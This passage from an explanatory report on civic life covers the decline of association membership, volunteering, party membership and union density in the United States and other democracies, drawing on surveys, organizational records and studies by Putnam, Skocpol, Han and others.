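| Spectators | 31% | 10% | 17% | 11% | 7% |
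| Outsiders | 31% | 11% | 13% | 5% | 3% |

By these figures, about four in five group members are Mobilizers or Connectors, who together make up 37 percent of adults. This is partly because membership was one of the questions used to sort people. Connectors belong to groups almost as often as Mobilizers, but few of them contact officials or go to local government meetings. An organizer could find large numbers of Connectors in existing groups, but would first have to get those groups involved in politics, as activist ministers did with their congregations in the American South.

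Spectators follow the news about as closely as Connectors do. In the past week, 85 percent had privately chatted about or shared news online, but only one in ten belonged to a group. They would probably hear about a threat to their interests, but most would have no association to respond through. Almost half of adults under 30 are Spectators, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and older.

Young people are as active as older people by some measures. In the Pew survey, 32 percent of adults under 30 had volunteered in the past year, compared with 25 percent of those 65 and older. A Marquette Law School poll of 1,021 adults in March 2025 found almost no difference by age in the share who volunteered or belonged to a civic or neighborhood group, at 33 percent of people under 30 and 35 percent of those 60 and over. The youngest members of Putnam's civic generation were about 85 by 2025, so most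 of the losses he expected from their deaths have already happened. Neither survey can show whether today's young people will keep joining as they age.

The Marquette figures also show that few people belong to the kind of association Putnam wrote about. Six percent of adults belonged to a business or civic group such as Rotary, the Masons or the League of Women Voters. In answer to another question, 13 percent said they belonged to a neighborhood association or other group concerned with local issues. Volunteering was much more common, at 28 percent, but a volunteer at a food bank may never attend a members' meeting or vote for the people who run it.

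The main official figures on volunteering come from the Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering. By their estimates, 30 percent of Americans volunteered through an organization in 2019, 23 percent in 2021 and 28 percent in 2023. By 2023, the rate had regained most of what it lost in the pandemic. Pew adjusted its sample to match the official 2023 rate, so its survey doesn't provide an independent check on that recovery.

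### The class gap in joining

Marquette found that 45 percent of college graduates volunteered or belonged to a civic or neighborhood group, compared with 28 percent of people without a degree. The gap is wider in the Pew survey. Graduates make up 35 percent of adults but more than half of both Mobilizers and Connectors. This implies that about 55 percent of graduates are in one of those two categories, compared with about 21 percent of people who never went beyond high school.

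Daniel Cox and Sam Pressler found a similar divide in *Disconnected* (2024), a report from the Survey Center on American Life. Americans without college degrees were less likely to join groups and had fewer friends. Of those with a high school education or less, 24 percent said they had no close friends, compared with 10 percent of college graduates. Campaigns have a hard time recruiting people who have few friends and belong to no groups.

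Cox and Pressler argue that the class divide in civic life is growing, but older data on group membership give this claim less support. Putnam found that membership had fallen by about a quarter at every level of education between 1974 and the mid-1990s. Costa and Kahn likewise found no difference in the trend between graduates and others, except that women with degrees joined more professional groups. The gap may have widened since, as unions and congregations lost members, but the break in the General Social Survey makes this hard to check.

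The gap matters for collective action because the people with the least money and job security need allies most. It also limits what the remaining groups can do. A residents' association made up mostly of college graduates may have skilled officers and good contacts at city hall, but few ties to the warehouse workers or home health aides whose support a wider campaign would need.

Participation varies by race and ethnicity as well as education. In the Marquette poll, 44 percent of Black adults volunteered or belonged to a civic or neighborhood group, compared with 33 percent of white adults and 30 percent of Hispanic adults. Black adults' greater church attendance explains part of the difference, but they were also more likely to belong to civic organizations with no direct connection to a church.

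## Surveys and membership records outside the United States

Only some associations lost members in other rich countries, although television, suburbs and two-career families spread there too. If those changes caused the American decline, they should have had a similar effect elsewhere. Political parties have lost members in nearly every long-established democracy, but in Britain, Sweden, Canada and the Netherlands, associations as a whole held steady or grew in the decades when Americans were leaving theirs. Volunteering has fallen more recently in England, Germany and Japan. Many other countries have no survey with the same question repeated for long enough to show a trend.

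### Early comparisons with the United States

In *Social Capital in Britain*, the political scientist Peter Hall (1999) examined whether the decline Putnam described had also occurred in Britain, which had long been as rich in associations as the United States. In surveys that asked people which types of association they belonged to, the average rose from 0.73 types per adult in 1959 to 1.12 in 1990. The surveys listed somewhat different types, so small differences mean little, but there was no sign of a large fall.

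Rising education explains much of the increase. Hall calculated that if British adults in 1959 had been as well educated as those in 1990, they would have averaged 0.94 memberships. Even after this adjustment, membership did not fall, whereas Costa and Kahn found a clear drop among Americans with similar education.

Nearly all of the British increase came from women, whose average number of memberships rose from 0.43 to 1.11 while men's rose from 1.05 to 1.13. Hall thinks women's access to higher education was the main reason. He also found no unusually civic generation, since people born in the 1940s and 1950s belonged to about as many associations as people born between the wars had at the same age, or more.

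Hall's evidence is less reassuring about the more demanding kinds of participation. Time diaries show that men with full-time jobs spent about as long on sociable activities outside the home in 1984 as in 1961. But their time on civic duties fell from six minutes a day to three, and their time in pubs rose from four minutes to 13. Women with full-time jobs increased their time on civic duties from two minutes to seven.

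The gap between classes also widened. Between 1959 and 1990, average memberships rose from 1.13 to 2.15 in the upper middle class, but only from 0.53 to 0.65 among low-skilled manual workers. *Trends in social capital* (2003) extended Hall's work with a survey that followed the same people from 1991 to 1998. Total membership held steady, but it depended increasingly on class, and many people joined or left from year to year.

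The political scientist Bo Rothstein also found no general decline in Sweden. In the 1990s about nine in ten Swedish adults belonged to at least one association. Free churches and temperance groups had shrunk since the 1950s, while sports and cultural groups had grown. Trust did not decline either, whereas in Britain the share of people who said they generally trusted others fell from 56 to 44 percent between 1959 and 1990.

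Membership figures can include people who have stopped attending, so Robert Andersen, James Curtis and Edward Grabb (2006) compared time diaries from Canada, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, covering the mid-1960s to the late 1990s. Time spent on associations fell clearly in the United States, especially after 1975, and stayed fairly stable in the other three countries. The American decline appeared only among women. It is hard to explain this pattern by television alone, since men and women in all four countries watched it.

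Putnam edited *Democracies in Flux* (2002), which covers Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, Sweden and the United States. He concluded that social capital had not declined everywhere. The countries mostly shared a decline in participation in elections, parties, unions and churches, while looser and more personal groups grew. He worried that the newer groups were less suited to pursuing collective goals. Unions, parties and churches had also been especially important for people with little money or education.

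The European findings are therefore only partly reassuring about collective action. If a running club replaces a union branch of the same size, the total number of memberships stays the same, but the runners may have no experience of bargaining with an employer or lobbying a council.

### Volunteering since the 1990s

More recent surveys ask mainly about volunteering, which only partly overlaps with membership. The table shows changes over periods when each survey's question stayed roughly the same.

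| Country | What the survey counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Unpaid help to a group or club at least once a month | 2019/20 to 2025/26 | 23% to 18% |
| Germany | Voluntary tasks at the time of the survey | 1999 to 2009 | 31% to 32% |
| Germany | Voluntary tasks in the past 12 months | 2014 to 2024 | 40% to 37% |
| Japan | Any volunteer activity in the past year | 2011 to 2021 | 26% to 18% |
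| Sweden | Unpaid work, usually through an organization | 1992 to 2024 | Little overall change |

The English figures come from the UK government's *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) and the Community Life Survey that preceded it. Monthly volunteering fell to 17 percent in the first year of the pandemic and has barely recovered. Grotz (2025), in *Volunteering Levels in England remain at historic low*, argues that the fall is part of a continuing trend, not just a break caused by the pandemic. Charity Times' *Volunteering rates rise but remain below pre-pandemic levels* supports this, giving a figure of 27 percent for 2013/14. But the survey switched from face-to-face interviews to online and paper questionnaires in 2016, which could account for much of the fall between 2013/14 and 2019/20, though the fall since then is better established.

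England has a class gap in volunteering like the American one. In 2025/26, 23 percent of people in managerial and professional jobs volunteered every month, compared with 12 percent of those in routine and manual jobs.

*Volunteering in Germany* (Fritzsche, Leven and colleagues 2026) reports the latest round of a telephone survey that has run every five years since 1999. The volunteering rate jumped from 32 percent in 2009 to 40 percent in 2014, but this is weak evidence of growth because interviewers in 2014 began asking about the past 12 months instead of current activity. The fall from 39.7 percent in 2019 to 36.7 percent in 2024 is more trustworthy, although slightly stricter rules about what counted as volunteering explain a small part of it.

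Of the people who still volunteer in Germany, 48 percent did so at least weekly in 2024, up from 42 percent in 2019. About a quarter held a management or board position, a share that has been stable for ten years. By this measure, which is closer to Putnam's count of committee members and officers, Germany's organizational base has shrunk only a little. Clubs remain the usual setting for volunteering, and the country has nearly five times as many of them as in the early 1960s, according to the German civic education agency bpb. Their character may be changing, though. The research group ZiviZ found that fewer sports clubs now see themselves as membership organizations.

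Volunteering was high and stable across Scandinavia from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, rising slightly, but volunteers' ties to organizations have weakened. In Denmark, more people volunteered in 2012 than in 2004, but they gave less time and were less likely to belong to the organizations they helped. Norden, the publishing arm of the Nordic governments' joint bodies, describes the same change across the region. A Dane who coaches a children's team without joining the club has no vote on who runs it and may not be on its membership list when organizers need people for a campaign.

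Dutch civic involvement also declined slowly between 2008 and 2020, after the stable period that the time diaries covered.

Japan's official time-use survey found almost no change in volunteering between 2011 and 2016. Nearly all of the fall in the table came between 2016 and 2021, and the 2021 survey took place during the pandemic. The survey runs every five years, so there is no later figure showing whether volunteers returned. Japan's neighborhood associations, which most households traditionally join, were shrinking before the pandemic. Across about 600 municipalities, the average share of households that belonged fell from about 78 percent in 2010 to 72 percent in 2020.

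### The loss of party members

The evidence of decline is much stronger for political parties. In *Going, going, . . . gone?* (2012), van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke collected the membership figures that parties reported in 27 European democracies. On average, 4.7 percent of eligible voters belonged to a party. In the 13 long-established democracies for which they had figures from around 1980, the number of members had nearly halved in three decades.

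| Country | Period | Change in party members | Members as share of voters at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 1993–2008 | Down 70% | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1980–2008 | Down 68% | 1.2% |
| Norway | 1980–2008 | Down 63% | 5.0% |
| France | 1978–2009 | Down 53% | 1.9% |
| Sweden | 1980–2008 | Down 47% | 3.9% |
| Austria | 1980–2008 | Down 29% | 17.3% |
| Germany | 1980–2007 | Down 27% | 2.3% |
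| Greece | 1980–2008 | Up 149% | 6.6% |
| Spain | 1980–2008 | Up 375% | 4.4% |

Greece and Spain came out of dictatorship only in the 1970s, so their parties started with very few members. Iceland is a more surprising exception, where party membership has risen since the 1990s and 30 to 40 percent of voters now belong to a party, according to the LSE's *Lessons from the Nordics* (2020).

Parties may exaggerate their membership, so van Biezen and colleagues compared their figures with a 2008 survey that covered 23 of the countries. The two agreed closely, which supports the figures for 2008 but doesn't test the earlier ones. Van Haute, in *Party membership in Europe*, notes that parties now keep better lists and can more easily remove people who have stopped paying, which would mean that some of the recorded decline is not real. She also warns against treating the years after 1945 as normal,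 because parties with mass memberships were rare before the war. *The Nature of Declining Party Membership in Denmark* (Togeby 1992) reports that 27 percent of Danish voters belonged to a party in 1947 and 7 percent in 1988. By 2008 the figure was about 4 percent.

Many of the members that parties lost had probably done little for them. Van Biezen and colleagues cite research which found that six out of seven Danish party members were inactive. They argue that membership has fallen so low that it may no longer indicate how well a party can organize. The remaining members are also less typical of the public. Public-sector employees made up 35 percent of German party members in 2009, far above their share of the workforce.

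Van Haute argues that party members still matter. They do more of the demanding campaign work than registered supporters or online followers, and they recruit others through everyday contact. Parties with active local branches also tend to win more votes. She finds that membership has fallen most steeply since 1990 in social democratic, conservative and Christian democratic parties, while Green and some radical right parties have grown from a much smaller base.

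Party membership in Britain can now rise and fall quickly. LabourList's *Labour membership drops by more than a fifth in 2025* (2026) reports that the Labour Party fell from 333,235 members to 264,754 in one year. The Greens had 186,441 members at the end of 2025, and the right-wing populist party Reform UK claimed more than 270,000 by August 2026. If Reform's claim is right, these three parties together have more members than van Biezen and colleagues counted in all the main British parties in 2008. People are evidently still willing to join parties, but a party that can lose a fifth of its members in a year is a less dependable base for a long campaign.

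Berman's account of Weimar Germany, which had many clubs but weak parties, gives a reason to worry about parties in particular. Germany today has many more clubs than it did in the 1960s, and its main parties have lost members. But its parties have public funding and decades of experience in government, so the comparison with Weimar is limited.

### Why levels differ between countries

Curtis, Baer and Grabb (2001), in *Nations of Joiners*, compared membership in 33 democracies in the 1990s. People tended to belong to more associations in countries with greater wealth, longer uninterrupted democracy, Protestant or mixed Christian populations, and liberal or social democratic political systems. Because these features often occur together, a comparison of 33 countries can't precisely separate their contributions.

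The effect of the welfare state on associations is hard to judge. The Nordic countries have some of the world's largest welfare states and highest rates of volunteering, which counts against a simple version of Tocqueville's fear that government would displace associations. One possible reason is that Nordic volunteers work mostly in sports and leisure, where they don't compete with public services. Rothstein adds that universal benefits may protect trust, because people have less reason to suspect their neighbors of cheating when everyone receives the same benefits under the same rules. But Sweden is also rich, historically Protestant and long democratic, and might have had many associations even with a smaller state.

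Governments can also pay associations directly. Hall credits British governments with sustaining voluntary groups by funding them and involving them in delivering social services. Germany ties part of its funding for parties to the money they raise from members, which gives them a reason to keep recruiting. The parties declined nonetheless.

Subsidies can preserve an association's formal structure better than its members' involvement. Sweden has long funded national youth organizations, but those rooted in the old popular movements have lost many members since the 1970s and 1980s, and some of the growing ones hold elections and meetings mainly to satisfy funding rules. Whether members would keep running a group without subsidies matters for collective action, especially if they might one day want to oppose the government that provides the money.

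Communist states pressed people into official unions, youth leagues and parties, and suppressed independent groups. The political scientist Marc Morjé Howard found that in the mid-1990s people in post-communist countries belonged to fewer than half as many associations on average as people in older democracies. He argued that they still distrusted formal organizations and relied on circles of close friends instead. New parties also needed members less, because they could reach voters through television from the start. Van Biezen and colleagues found that 3.0 percent of voters in post-communist countries belonged to a party, compared with 5.6 percent in Western and Southern Europe.

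These low levels do not by themselves show a decline in voluntary activity. When the Czech Republic lost 70 percent of its party members, for instance, much of the loss came from the former ruling Communist Party and its satellite. High membership is not always a sign of voluntary activity either. Hefele and Muzergues (2026) note in *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe* that many people in the Western Balkans join a party to get a job or access to services. These members have a strong selective incentive, in Olson's sense, but it makes them dependent on the people in power.

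The German volunteering survey provides one of the few long records for a formerly communist region. Eastern Germans volunteered less than western Germans in 1999, and the gap narrowed until 2019 but has not narrowed since. In 2024, 34.0 percent of eastern Germans and 37.3 percent of western Germans volunteered. But eastern Germany joined a rich democracy with many established clubs, so its recovery may be a poor guide to Poland or Romania.

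### Where repeated surveys are missing

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study cover enough countries to test for a general decline, but changes in their questions make long trends hard to interpret. In the 1990–91 round, 82 percent of Americans belonged to at least one association, a rate that only Iceland, Sweden and the Netherlands exceeded, according to Brookings' *America's Civic Condition*. From the mid-1990s, the World Values Survey asked people whether they were active members, inactive members or not members of each type of group, while the European study continued to ask only whether they belonged. Both surveys count types of group rather than individual memberships, so the data don't change when someone leaves two of three sports clubs.

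National series have gaps as well. The table of organization membership in Statistics Norway's *Volunteering, political participation and trust, survey on living conditions* (2020) starts in 2011 and ends in 2020, just as the pandemic disrupted club life. In most post-communist countries and much of East Asia, party membership lists and occasional surveys are easier to find than surveys that have asked the same question about associations for decades, so researchers often can't tell whether low membership there reflects a decline or has been normal for as long as people have been free to join.

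## Organizational records on the shift from mass-membership federations to professional advocacy

Surveys can show how many people belong to a group, but they rarely show whether its members meet, whether they elect officers or whether the group has branches in other towns, so researchers have turned to the organizations' own records. Most of the largest American associations were once federations of local chapters run by elected volunteers. Since the 1960s those federations have shrunk, while professional advocacy groups have multiplied. Paid staff run these groups on behalf of supporters who mostly give money. Whether the growth of advocacy groups caused the federations to shrink is disputed.

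### A record of the largest associations

No complete list of nineteenth-century American associations exists, so *A Nation of Organizers* (Skocpol, Ganz and Munson 2000) looked for every association that had ever enrolled at least 1 percent of American adults, or 1 percent of men or women if it was open to only one sex. The researchers excluded churches and political parties. They took candidates from directories and histories and looked for evidence of each one's size. Fifty-eight associations met the threshold, 46 of them before the 1940s.

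Of those 46, only the Masons date from the colonial period. Ten began between 1819 and 1859, 27 between 1860 and 1899, and eight after that. Skocpol and her colleagues think the Civil War encouraged the late-century wave because Northerners had learned to raise volunteers town by town and state by state, and came out of the war with a stronger sense of national purpose.

Thirty-four of the 46 had local chapters, state bodies and a national body, with elected representatives at the higher levels, much like American government. The Odd Fellows, a fraternal order that English workingmen brought to the United States, set the pattern in Baltimore in the 1820s. They dropped the English system, in which committees of notables coordinated the lodges, and wrote a constitution that resembled the country's own. Groups with political aims had a practical reason to copy this model, since it let them lobby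 state legislatures and Congress at the same time. Purely social groups copied it because it was familiar and respected.

Temperance campaigners tried several forms of organization. The American Temperance Society was too centralized to keep its popular appeal and turned into a publishing and lobbying office. The Washingtonians of the 1840s had few rules and no state or national body, and their groups faded when the initial enthusiasm did. The groups that lasted were the Sons of Temperance and the Good Templars, which combined lodges with elected higher bodies.

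A list of very large associations will be full of federations, because a club in one town can't enroll 1 percent of the country. As a check, Skocpol and her colleagues examined directories from about 1910 for 26 cities. On average, 78 percent of the groups in a city, including churches and unions, belonged to a wider federation. They then traced named groups in eight small cities through four directories between about 1890 and 1920. They called a group stable if it appeared in at least three directories in a row or in the last two.

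| Kind of group | Share that was stable |
|---|---|
| Religious congregations | 79% |
| Chapters of the largest federations | 60% |
| Chapters of smaller federations | 30% |
| Unions | 24% |
| Local groups with no federation | 19% |

The comparison is partly circular, since a federation grew large in part because its chapters survived. But the federations' own reports describe how officers helped chapters survive by traveling to struggling lodges, excusing them from dues in hard times, and raising money when a meeting hall burned down.

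Federations also helped strangers organize. David Royal joined the Knights of Pythias, a fraternal order, in Delaware in 1868 and moved to Minneapolis the next spring to build railroad cars. He talked about the order at work until he had 13 names, then wrote to its national head, who sent him forms and instructions and put him in touch with another member who had just arrived from Indianapolis. The order gave the two men a set of rules and a reason to trust each other, and their lodge opened in July 1870.

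### Who learned to lead, and who was kept out

The largest federations had as many as 15,000 to 17,000 chapters, and each chapter might need a dozen officers and committee leaders a year. At that rate, a federation of 16,000 chapters would have had about 190,000 posts to fill each year. Skocpol estimated in The American Prospect (2004) that 3 to 5 percent of American adults held leadership roles in the 20 largest federations in 1955. These leaders learned to run meetings, handle money and keep records. Many federations mixed social classes, so a factory worker or clerk could win local office and rise to a district, state or national post.

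People often joined mass-membership federations for company, recreation or help in hard times, and took an interest in public questions later. This is close to Olson's account of lobbying as a by-product of other services. A single-cause advocacy group attracts mainly people who already care about that cause.

These federations usually crossed class lines but no other major social lines. Skocpol calls the traditional fellowship federations "usually racist and gender-exclusive". The Elks admitted only white members until 1973, and the Ku Klux Klan is one of the 46 associations on her list. But the Good Templars elected women and Black members as leaders, and women ran large federations of their own, such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union.

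### How the American Legion won the GI Bill

Veterans of the First World War founded the American Legion in 1919 as a federation of local posts. By late 1943, wounded men were coming home from the Second World War and waiting months for disability payments. The Legion's national office collected these cases from its state branches and took them to Congress. Harry Colmery, a former national commander, then drafted a single bill that offered veterans education, home loans and unemployment pay.

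Legion members lobbied their own representatives, and because the Legion had posts throughout the country, it could reach both conservatives and liberals. When a House-Senate committee deadlocked in June 1944, Legion officials found an absent congressman in Georgia and rushed him to Washington to break the tie. The Legion also stood to gain, according to The American Prospect, because each of the 16 million people who served in the war was a potential member.

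The Legion deserves only part of the credit, because the Roosevelt administration had already proposed narrower education benefits and few politicians wanted to vote against soldiers in wartime. Many Southern posts excluded Black veterans. Access to the law's benefits was also unequal, because local officials, especially in the South, often kept Black veterans from using them.

### Paid staff, direct mail and foundation grants

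Between 1960 and 1990 the number of national associations grew from about 6,000 to 23,000. Groups concerned with social welfare and public affairs grew from roughly 360 (6 percent of the total) to 3,900 (17 percent). Over the same period the old fellowship federations and blue-collar unions lost members and chapters, while elite professional societies declined much less.

Skocpol thinks the federal government encouraged the change by taking on new tasks, such as enforcing civil rights law. Groups that wanted to influence agencies and courts needed lawyers and lobbyists more than lodges. They could also raise money in new ways. In the nineteenth century Frances Willard built the Woman's Christian Temperance Union by crossing the country to recruit organizers, who founded local chapters. Marian Wright Edelman started the Children's Defense Fund in 1973 with foundation grants and a staff of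 experts. John Gardner used a few large donations to set up a mailing list for Common Cause, which campaigns for cleaner government.

A group that needs $2 million a year could collect $10 in dues from each of 200,000 members, which would take thousands of volunteer treasurers. Or it could raise $1 million in grants and $40 from each of 25,000 people who respond to a mailed appeal. The second method is easier and leaves the staff in control, but it involves an eighth as many people and gives them no reason to meet.

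The older federations were meanwhile losing some of the people they had relied on for leaders. Skocpol argues that as ideals of racial and sexual equality spread, young and educated Americans became reluctant to join associations with a history of exclusion. Earlier wars had sent millions of men into veterans' groups, but the Vietnam War divided classes and generations. This account rests largely on timing and explains only part of the decline, since memberships also fell among less educated people. In The American Prospect's *Unsolved Mysteries* (2001), Skocpol suggests that some parents who left the Elks or a women's club may have been spending Saturdays with other parents at children's games, and that surveys might miss such involvement.

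Small groups of experts won rights that the large federations had not sought. From 1970 the Women's Equity Action League, made up largely of professional women, filed sex discrimination complaints against more than 200 colleges. Its work helped bring about Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. The political scientist Jeffrey Berry, whom Skocpol cites, found that citizen groups increasingly beat business in Congress on causes such as the environment. But he also found that liberal groups became less likely to join older liberal organizations in campaigns for redistribution, and favored issues that appealed to their middle-class supporters.

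### Whether groups without members displaced the others

Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers*, tested whether staff-run groups drove out membership groups, which should have raised the staff-run share of all advocacy groups. Using successive editions of a national directory of associations, they traced 4,832 public affairs organizations and analyzed those founded between 1965 and 1997. Groups without members grew greatly in number, but so did groups with members, which made up between 59 and 69 percent of the total throughout. The share without members was highest in 1968, before most of the growth.

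Walker and colleagues also tested whether having many membership groups discouraged people from founding groups without members, and vice versa. Among peace and human rights organizations, more membership groups appeared after groups without members had become more common. Among women's organizations, the evidence of displacement was weak and limited to the years before 1978. In all three fields, having more membership groups encouraged people to found groups without members. They think the two kinds help each other. The Industrial Areas Foundation, for example, has no individual members, but its staff help congregations and neighborhoods build local organizations.

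This is good evidence against the simplest version of the displacement claim, but it has two important limits. The directory section the researchers used leaves out most lodges and social clubs, where Skocpol found the steepest losses. They also counted each organization equally, whatever its size. If a federation with 1 million members lost half of them while five new groups each signed up 20,000 donors and called them members, the number of membership groups would rise from one to six, but total membership would fall to 600,000.

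Walker and his colleagues accept that "membership" may have come to mean less, but they could not measure this directly. They found that the share of membership groups with any regional, state or local chapters rose from about 21 percent in 1974 to over 40 percent in 1998. This is evidence against a general move to central offices, though it doesn't show how many people attended the chapters or what they did there.

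Paid staff don't always discourage volunteers. Kleidman (1994) found that professional staff had mixed effects in every campaign he examined, sometimes doing work volunteers might have done and sometimes making it easier for volunteers to take part.

### Mobilizing people and organizing them

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han asks why some local chapters get far more from their volunteers than others. She distinguishes mobilizing, or getting already motivated people to act, from organizing, or developing people's motivation and skills so that they can lead others. A mobilizer might ask 500 supporters to sign a petition, while an organizer might ask ten of them to plan a meeting and afterward help them work out what went wrong. Han uses the term "lone wolves" for leaders who do neither and rely on research or legal briefs.

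Han studied two national organizations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists, and withheld their real names. She told Good Authority, a political science site, that she paired chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities with similar people but differed in how well they engaged volunteers. The high-engagement chapters both mobilized and organized. According to *How Organizations Develop Activists*, Commons Library's summary of the book, they gave volunteers work to do together, let them choose their own methods, and showed them how each task fitted into the campaign. They also coached volunteers and set up temporary teams with clear goals. According to the forum post *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, all three high-engagement environmental chapters combined social and political gatherings, and none of the low-engagement ones did.

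The pairing rules out some obvious explanations, such as a richer town or a more popular issue. But Han compared only a few chapters, and enthusiastic volunteers may have made it easier for leaders to delegate. Her field experiments help with this problem. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an organization's messages responded to their goals and referred to a shared past and future. The experiments tested messages, though, not years of coaching. In *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (Stepick, Rule and colleagues 2015), the organizer Joy Cushman points out that both organizations' members were probably mostly white and middle or upper class. Workers with unpredictable shifts may find it harder to accept the responsibility that Han's organizers offer.

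A federation's formal structure doesn't guarantee this kind of participation. The Democratic Socialists of America has chapters, elected leaders and member dues, much like the older federations. But Purucker (2026) found that people typically joined individually and online, and that a group of activists dominated chapter life while many others were members only on paper.

### Where people can still learn these skills

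Han and her colleagues later tried to map the places where Americans can learn to act together. They linked 1.8 million nonprofit tax records to the organizations' websites and used machine learning to identify groups that offered what they call civic opportunity: membership, volunteering, public events or political action. *The Uneven Landscape of Civic Opportunity in the United States* (Kim 2024) reports that more than 560,000 groups offered at least one of these. Counties that were better educated, less poor and mostly white had more such groups.

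Religious groups and social or fraternal groups made up 37 percent of the total and were the main providers in 85 percent of counties, according to the research team's post *The Unequal Landscape of Civic Opportunity in America*. The National Civic League's *Mapping Civic Opportunity in America* reports that poorer counties depended more heavily on these groups, and that groups offering several kinds of opportunity tended to have less money than groups offering only one. Nonprofit wealth would therefore be a poor guide to a county's organizational base.

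The map also supports Skocpol's account of the federations. About 70 percent of its federated membership groups were founded before the 1980s and only 15 percent in 2000 or later, although 61 percent of all groups were less than about two decades old. The map covers only groups that still exist, so it shows that few new federations have formed but not how many old ones have closed.

During the pandemic, volunteers were more likely to form mutual aid groups, which delivered food and supplies, in places with more civic opportunity. Existing groups may have taught people the necessary skills, or these places may have had more residents with free time and money. The map also relies on what groups advertise, so it may include a lodge whose website invites new members but whose meetings draw only six people, and omit a busy club that has no website.

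### What a mailing list can do in a long conflict

Han told Good Authority that collecting 1,000 signatures once took weeks of walking, but a well-targeted email can now do it in hours. A mailing list can also bring in small donations year after year, which suits conflicts that lawyers fight in court or lobbyists fight in committee rooms. Expert staff can follow a complicated regulation long after most supporters have lost interest.

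Oliver and Furman (1989) argue that what makes a national organization financially strong differs from what makes its members active. People on a national organization's list usually don't know who else is on it, so they can't share the costs of a strike or look after one another's children. During the Montgomery bus boycott, distant donors could have paid for the court case, but only people nearby could have driven others to work.

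A long conflict also forces people to decide when to compromise and whom to follow if a leader resigns or goes to jail. Members of a federation can debate these decisions in their chapters and vote on them. Donors on an advocacy group's mailing list can usually only stop giving, and if the group's office closes, they have no easy way to find one another.

Organizers can combine a contact list with local teams. In Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighborhood teams, which brought in 2.2 million volunteers in all. The campaign used data and email to find people, then trained some of them to lead others. However, the teams had a candidate and an election date to work toward, and volunteers didn't elect the people who ran the campaign.

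## Union decline and its measured political effects

Trade unions still have the local branches, elected officers and regular dues that most professional advocacy groups lack, but a much smaller share of American workers belong to one than in the 1950s. This decline is easier to measure than that of clubs, because the government has asked workers about union membership every year since 1983. Some states have passed laws that weaken unions while their neighbors have not, so researchers can estimate how politics changes when unions lose money and members. Voter turnout appears to fall, and fewer workers say that anyone asked them to vote.

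### Union density since the 1930s

Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, fell from 20.1 percent in 1983 to 10.0 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Most of the loss came in the private sector. CEPR, a left-leaning research center in Washington, reports that density fell from 16.5 to 5.9 percent there, but only from 36.7 to 32.9 percent in the public sector. Each sector now has a little over 7 million union members, although the private sector employs more than five times as many people.

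The 2025 figures average only 11 months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. When CEPR recalculated earlier years without October, the national rate generally changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A change of that size is tiny compared with the long decline, but it is as large as the apparent rise from 9.9 percent in 2024.

Estimates for the years before 1983 rely heavily on unions' own records and don't match the survey exactly. They put density at a little over a tenth of nonfarm workers in the early 1930s and about a third from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Density today is therefore close to its level just before the fastest growth in American union history. That growth followed a 1935 law protecting private-sector workers' right to bargain collectively, and then the labor shortage of World War II.

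The remaining members are also better educated. In 1983 fewer than one in five had a bachelor's degree, and by 2025 nearly half did. This partly reflects a more educated workforce, but it means unions now do less to offset the class gap in who joins other groups.

### Other rich countries

Across the mostly rich democracies of the OECD, the average share of employees in a union fell from about 30 percent in 1985 to about 16 percent in the late 2010s. The exceptions are mainly Nordic countries. Roughly two-thirds of employees in Sweden and Denmark belong to a union, and in both countries unions have long run the funds that pay unemployment benefits, an arrangement known as the Ghent system. Workers can usually join the fund without joining the union, but many join both.

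Unemployment insurance run by union-linked funds gives workers a selective incentive to join unions, and membership has fallen where governments or competitors have weakened that incentive. Sweden sharply raised the fees for its funds in 2007, and the share of workers in unions fell from 77 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2008. From the early 1990s, Finnish workers could join a fund with no union ties, and the economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo (2006) concluded that this was a major cause of the decline in membership that followed.

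The share of workers who belong to a union is only a rough guide to what unions can do. About one in ten French employees is a member, yet union contracts cover most of the workforce because the government extends them to whole industries. In 2023 French unions brought out more than a million people on a single day to protest a higher pension age, but the government still raised it.

### Why density fell

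Union density has fallen within industries, so the most familiar explanation, that jobs moved from heavily unionized factories to less unionized offices, cannot explain all of the decline. Between 2000 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, density dropped from 17.5 to 11.1 percent in construction, from 26.0 to 14.3 percent in transportation and utilities, and from 14.9 to 7.7 percent in manufacturing, where workers are now less likely than the average American employee to belong to a union.

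Union density can fall without any worker quitting a union. Suppose unionized workplaces employ 20 percent of workers and lose 3 percent of their jobs each year, while other workplaces add 3 percent. After 20 years, density would be 7 percent. Unions therefore have to keep organizing new workplaces to hold their share. The sociologist Bruce Western and the economist Henry Farber (2001) found that this kind of uneven job growth accounted for most of the private-sector decline between 1973 and 1998.

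Foreign competition helps explain why unionized factories lost jobs, but it explains much less of the union decline in construction, because employers can't move building sites abroad. Canada trades heavily with the United States and also faced global competition and new technology, but its union density is nearly three times the U.S. level.

Differences in law and employer opposition are a more likely reason for the gap with Canada. American workers usually have to win a workplace election, which gives managers time to campaign against the union. Kate Bronfenbrenner (2009) studied elections held between 1999 and 2003 and found that employers threatened to close the site in 57 percent of them and fired workers in 34 percent. Much of her evidence came from union organizers, who may have overstated the opposition. Cleaner evidence comes from British Columbia, which replaced certification by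 signed cards with mandatory votes in 1984 and later changed back. Chris Riddell (2004) found that the success rate of union drives there fell by about 19 percentage points under voting and recovered by about the same amount when card certification returned.

### Right-to-work laws and the Janus ruling

An American union must bargain for every worker in the group it represents, including those who don't join. Unions therefore sought contracts that required all of these workers to pay dues or a fee. In 1947 Congress let states ban such requirements, and about half now have these bans, known as right-to-work laws.

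Bans on mandatory union fees create a free-rider problem. If a contract raises pay by $2,000 a year and dues are $600, a worker who leaves the union keeps the raise and saves $600. If one worker in five does this, the union loses a fifth of its dues but still has to bargain for everyone. Supporters of the bans argue that nobody should have to fund an organization they oppose.

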